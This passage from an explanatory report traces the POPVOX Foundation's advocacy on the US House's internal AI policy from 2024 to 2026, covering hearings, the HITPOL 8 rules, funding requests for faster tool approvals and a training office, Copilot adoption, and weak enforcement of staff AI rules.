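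Wilson and Swift praised the House for responding "proactively" to generative AI, citing its user guidance and staff working group. They did not mention the draft policy that the CAO had sent to the committee the month before. The foundation is not known to have commented publicly on that draft, either at the January hearing or in its 2024 publications. The CAO had not published the draft, so the foundation may not have seen it. It could also have commented privately.

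While the policy awaited approval, the foundation's Marci Harris gave written testimony for the Committee on House Administration's July 23 hearing, *Congress in a Post-Chevron World* (2024). The hearing was about a Supreme Court decision that ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Steil saw the ruling as a chance for Congress to take back power from the agencies. Morelle argued that it empowered judges and made Congress's shortage of staff and expertise more urgent.

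The foundation's August report, "Future-Proofing Congress", used the same ruling to argue for a stronger Congress. According to FedManager's *A More Modern Congress*, the report called the years since 2019 a "Golden Age" of congressional modernization and praised the creation of the House Digital Service. It also returned to the pacing problem, citing social media as a recent example. Harris urged Congress to build on its recent gains in capacity.

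Later that month the foundation recommended changes to the rules that the House would adopt in January 2025. The Washington Times (2024) covered the recommendations on August 22, six days before HITPOL 8 took effect. None of the 16 items was about AI. The foundation's first priority was to create a House Chief Data Officer, who would keep a map of the chamber's data, help the public find legislative data and monitor whether committees could get the agency data they needed for oversight. Its other two top priorities were a joint committee on keeping Congress running in an emergency and a simpler House schedule.

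The closest the foundation's public list came to AI was a request for more money and staff for the Committee on House Administration, partly because of the growing importance of "emerging technologies" in the House. The omission makes some sense, because the committee could regulate staff use of AI through its own policies without a vote of the whole chamber. But the House went further than the list had asked and put AI into its January 2025 rules package. The package included a reference to HITPOL 8 that POPVOX Foundation's *Next Steps on New AI Rules* reproduces.

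### The foundation in the flash reports

The committee named POPVOX Foundation once in its eight flash reports, in a footnote to the last one, from December 2024. The committee wrote that many experts had advised Congress on how to influence AI, but far fewer on how AI should influence Congress. For the second group, it cited the Westminster Foundation for Democracy's AI guidelines for parliaments, POPVOX Foundation's AI page and Bússola Tech, a think tank on the modernization of parliaments. The footnote shows that the committee knew the foundation's work and thought it worth recommending. But it introduces questions for the next Congress and appeared nearly four months after HITPOL 8 took effect, so it is not evidence of who shaped the policy.

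In July the committee reported that it had recently taken part in events on sharing good practice among parliaments, and it named Congress 2076 as one of the organizers. *Congress 2076 Project Retrospective* describes Congress 2076 as a POPVOX Foundation project on how Congress should change. The committee and the foundation were therefore in contact between April and June 2024, while the CAO was consulting on the draft. The committee did not report what they discussed.

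## 2025 and 2026: the foundation's criticism of the policy, and what the House changed

In January 2025 the newly elected House adopted a rules package that told the Committee on House Administration, the Clerk, the CAO and other officers to "continue efforts to integrate artificial intelligence technologies" into the chamber's operations, in line with HITPOL 8. POPVOX Foundation quoted the paragraph containing this instruction in its newsletter that month.

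The House listed three tasks for the officers. They were to draw on HITPOL 8 for guardrails and principles to guide members and institutional offices "if they choose" to use AI. They were to explore how AI could streamline administrative work and help staff make decisions. They were also to keep improving AI tools for drafting, analyzing and comparing legislative texts, some of which the Clerk's Comparative Print Suite could already do.

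An officer could comply by continuing existing projects, because the paragraph contained no deadline, budget or reporting duty. But the whole House had now endorsed the priorities of HITPOL 8, which previously had the approval of only one committee. The instruction covers only the 2025–2026 Congress, so it will lapse in January 2027 unless the next House renews it.

### What the foundation wanted changed

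POPVOX Foundation welcomed the paragraph and suggested that the House revise HITPOL 8 to "encourage responsible innovation and prioritize Members' representational duties". It also suggested an AI working group of technical, policy and oversight experts to coordinate the House's efforts, with an outside panel to advise it. Its third suggestion was more staff training, along with funding for AI projects at Congress's support agencies and for pilots run by the House Digital Service.

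HITPOL 8 was less than five months old, and the foundation did not say which provisions it would rewrite. The appeal to representational duties also raises a difficulty, because those duties include answering constituents' letters and helping them deal with federal agencies, which involves some of the most private information an office holds. A policy that put this work first would soon conflict with the rule against giving chatbots sensitive data.

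The working group would have given outsiders the formal role they lacked in the drafting of HITPOL 8, and the foundation would have been an obvious candidate for the advisory panel.

In July 2025 the foundation published a new edition of its model office policy, the *Generative AI Use Policy*. In an office that adopted it, staff could not give AI tools people's account numbers, medical records or immigration details. The same ban would cover confidential committee material, unpublished draft bills, internal strategy, personnel information and private emails. They could not use AI to make deepfakes, invent quotations or attribute false statements to the member. Before using a tool, they would have to check that their chamber's technology office had approved it.

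The template may be stricter than House guidance on legislative drafting. In 2026, that guidance allowed staff to use AI to help write a bill but not to finalize it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One Republican aide said he used Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to write amendments to spending bills. If his office had followed the template, he would have had to keep unpublished text out of Copilot. The foundation wanted faster approvals and more experiments, but it did not ask offices to relax their data rules.

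### The December hearing and the case for caution

The modernization subcommittee invited Wilson to its hearing on December 17, 2025, to describe how other legislatures communicate with constituents. *Testimony for the Committee on House Administration's Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation* (Wilson, 2025) gives several examples. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses AI to sort public comments on draft laws into themes, and some drafts attract tens of thousands of comments. The European Parliament has a chatbot, built on Anthropic's Claude, that lets anyone search more than two million documents.

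Wilson then argued that the House had the technology and the people to do similar things, but that its own processes were holding it back. She asked the subcommittee to have the CAO publish its security requirements and purchasing rules, and to explore shorter contracts and "sandboxes" where offices could test tools before the whole House adopted them. She also wanted faster cybersecurity reviews, and she urged House leaders to choose a successor to Szpindor who would prioritize innovation.

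Wilson's main example of delay was the foundation's own chatbot, a free, open-source guide to Congress for new staff and interns. A congressional sponsor had submitted it for approval in February 2025, and ten months later the House had neither approved nor rejected it. Wilson said members had reported similar delays with other tools, but she gave no figures for the House as a whole. She openly acknowledged that the foundation was waiting for a decision from the review process it was criticizing.

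The CAO had reasons to be careful. In 2024 its cybersecurity office banned Copilot because the tool might leak House data to cloud services the House had not approved, according to IBTimes UK's *US Lawmakers Tighten Grip on AI, Bans Copilot for Staff*. A bad decision about a tool can also harm people who had no say in it, such as constituents whose letters leak or other offices on the same network.

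The foundation accepts much of this. In spring 2026, Wilson wrote in the foundation's newsletter, *Keeping Pace*, that Congress had "one of the most targeted cybersecurity environments in the world". She told staff about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic was letting selected organizations use the model to check their systems, but as far as the foundation knew, Congress was not one of them.

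The disagreement is mainly about which products need a full review. In March 2026 Wilson told House appropriators that the CAO's technology office put every submission through the same process, whatever its risk. She said that waits of more than a year were "not uncommon" and that some applicants never got a formal answer. She proposed a quicker review for low-risk products and a full review for those that would handle sensitive data about members or constituents.

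This would be a sensible way to use a small security staff, but one of her examples of low risk, minor updates to software the House had already approved, is open to dispute. In 2024, Clocker had wanted to review approved software again when it gained new AI features. A vendor might well describe a new AI assistant as a minor update, even though it sent data to a new place.

### The 2026 funding requests

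The faster reviews were one of three items for which Wilson requested money in the fiscal 2027 budget:

- **$1 million for a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office (C-TECH).** This would be an independent, nonpartisan House office that helped members and staff use approved AI tools.
- **$650,000 for experiments at eight support bodies.** The Congressional Budget Office would get $250,000, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) $100,000, and six smaller recipients $50,000 each.
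- **$500,000 for the CAO's technology office.** It would hire more people to assess products and set up the risk-based review.

C-TECH would start with six staff, who would run training, hold office hours and contact offices without waiting for them to call. Wilson modeled it on the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which the House created in the 2019–2020 Congress to fill another gap in its support for members.

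Most of her evidence of need came from her own training sessions. In every one, she said, staff told her they felt behind, did not know what the rules allowed and were overwhelmed about how to start. The CAO's AI Center of Excellence still had no staff or money of its own. The House had begun its own Copilot training only in February 2026, and Microsoft delivered it. Microsoft can presumably teach Copilot well, but it has little reason to tell staff when a competitor's chatbot would suit a task better.

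Wilson's testimony makes a better case for training than for a separate office, because she did not explain in it why six people inside the CAO's organization could not do the same work. She later told Tews that the chambers' technology offices are reluctant to tell members how to use approved tools, which may be one reason. Staff might also ask more candid questions of an office that did not police the network.

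The experimentation fund reflected the foundation's preference for small trials over large purchases. Each recipient would compare at least two products. The staff who did the substantive work would lead the tests and would not need a technical background. Wilson left out the GAO because it already had an innovation lab.

She contrasted this with a $5.4 million request from the Library of Congress for an AI platform that CRS, its policy research arm, could train on confidential congressional data. The acting librarian had said that CRS could not accept a single invented fact or bad citation. Wilson replied that no AI system could meet that standard, so the platform would go unused. She added that CRS had tested AI on bill summaries for years and still had thousands of bills waiting to be summarized.

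She was right that demanding perfect software would rule out all software. But members rely on CRS to be accurate, so an error in one of its summaries could do more harm than the same error in a staffer's first draft. CRS could have people check each summary, though this would use up some of the time saved.

Two of Wilson's colleagues made separate requests, according to the witness list in the American Governance Institute's collection *Legislative branch appropriations documents*. Danielle Stewart asked for the full $10 million for the Modernization Initiatives Account. Anne Meeker asked for a casework liaison office inside the CAO's organization, although Wilson wanted C-TECH to be independent.

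The House Appropriations Committee approved the fiscal 2027 bill 34 to 28 on May 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). The bill would give the bodies it covers $5.442 billion, a cut of 1.7%. Wilson's three requests came to about 0.04% of that sum.

None of the 18 amendments the committee considered was about C-TECH. The closest to the foundation's concerns was a package that included report language on an innovation project for the House's correspondence system. The amendments don't show whether the committee took up any of Wilson's requests in the bill or the accompanying report. As of July 30, the House had not voted on the bill, so Congress had not enacted any fiscal 2027 money for C-TECH.

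### Rules that the public cannot read

House staff can read the chamber's AI guidance on HouseNet, its internal website, but the public cannot. In FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*, Wilson objected that the secrecy made it hard to hold either chamber to account or compare it with the executive branch.

The foundation has tried to fill the gap with an online tracker based on its own review of House and Senate documents. The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* cited the foundation when it listed the House's approved chatbots in March 2026, so the public was learning about the rules partly from a group that wanted to change them. The foundation's list seems to have been accurate, because the Washington Post later obtained internal policies itself and named the same four products.

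Spending records are a poor substitute for a published list. POPVOX, Harris's company, searched the chambers' records for payments to AI vendors. It found no explicit match for OpenAI, Anthropic or Copilot in the Senate data, though the Senate has approved ChatGPT and already has Copilot in its Microsoft software. The company warned that the lack of matches did not prove the Senate was not using AI.

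Wilson, who wrote the overview "Where the House and Senate are on Internal Use of AI" for the foundation, also argues that many people inside Congress do not know the rules. The page for *An Artificially Intelligent Congress*, an episode of the Congress podcast Highway to Hill on which she discussed the subject, mentions her concern about "shadow AI users who don't know the rules". Publishing the guidance would let outside trainers, reporters and constituents check what an office is allowed to do, but it would not solve that problem, since staff can already read it.

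### What House staff can use now

House staff had one approved chatbot at the end of 2023 and four by June 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. They now have more to choose from than staff in the Senate, which has not approved Claude.

The Senate seems to have allowed more kinds of data into chatbots than the House did. Wilson told FedScoop that the Senate had adopted a two-tier system in October 2025, with one level of approval for non-sensitive data and another for official Senate data. In March 2026 it cleared ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for the second level. House staff had more chatbots to choose from than in 2023, but they still could not enter constituent information, such as the details in a letter about a missing tax refund.

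The House's largest change was to adopt Copilot, which the CAO had banned a year earlier. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the House bought 6,000 licenses in the summer of 2025, and offices could sign up from January 2026. Officials thought Copilot was more secure because the House already ran on Microsoft software and could keep its work inside one system.

About half the licenses were in use by August 2026, and the House had extended the deal. Wilson's argument about training could explain why the rest were idle, but there are other possible reasons. Copilot won't write criticism of parties, politicians or political groups, which makes it much less useful to a press secretary, and staff could also use three other approved chatbots.

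The House has been slower with AI agents, which can carry out a whole task without a person directing each step. Wilson wrote in her spring newsletter that neither chamber had formally approved them for internal use. She reported that Defense Department personnel had meanwhile built more than 103,000 agents in about five weeks. That count reflects how quickly the executive branch was moving, but it doesn't measure how many of the agents were useful.

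It is unclear whether the House has revised HITPOL 8. In December 2025 Wilson still referred to the approval process in the "September 2024 House AI Policy", and in March 2026 The Spokesman-Review also cited the 2024 policy, which suggests that the House had not replaced it. But the committee had promised to review the policy every year, and it could have amended the unpublished text without telling the public.

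The evidence that the House did not form the working group proposed by Wilson's foundation is also indirect. She did not mention one in either testimony, and she would have had good reason to if it existed.

### Enforcement

The Washington Post reported that the few rules in the House and Senate were "poorly understood and seldom enforced". Its reporters interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers, some anonymously, and obtained internal policies from both chambers. The documents are good evidence of what the rules say, but the interviews are weaker evidence of how many people know or follow them, because Congress has thousands of staffers and the reporters did not survey a random sample.

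The examples still show how easily an office can lose track of the rules. A former senior House aide said his office had subscribed to ChatGPT and Claude and let staff use them as they liked, and he did not know whether staff had followed the rules. Another Republican aide had put years of text messages and all his phone contacts into a personal Claude account to build a database of reporters. He knew that constituent data was off limits but was unsure about the rest.

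The most public mistake came in the summer of 2026, when an aide to Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, submitted a summary of an amendment to the annual defense bill that included a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". According to the Post, this broke no House rule. Luna defended the aide and said most staff used AI. The aide had evidently not read the text closely before submitting it, a failure of the human review that the committee's guardrails call for.

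The House relies largely on staff to report violations by their colleagues or themselves. Someone who doesn't know a rule is unlikely to report a breach of it, so the lack of any known discipline is not good evidence that people are complying. Both chambers encourage offices to write their own AI policies, and a House office is supposed to have one before it gets Copilot. The Post could not establish how many offices had written one.
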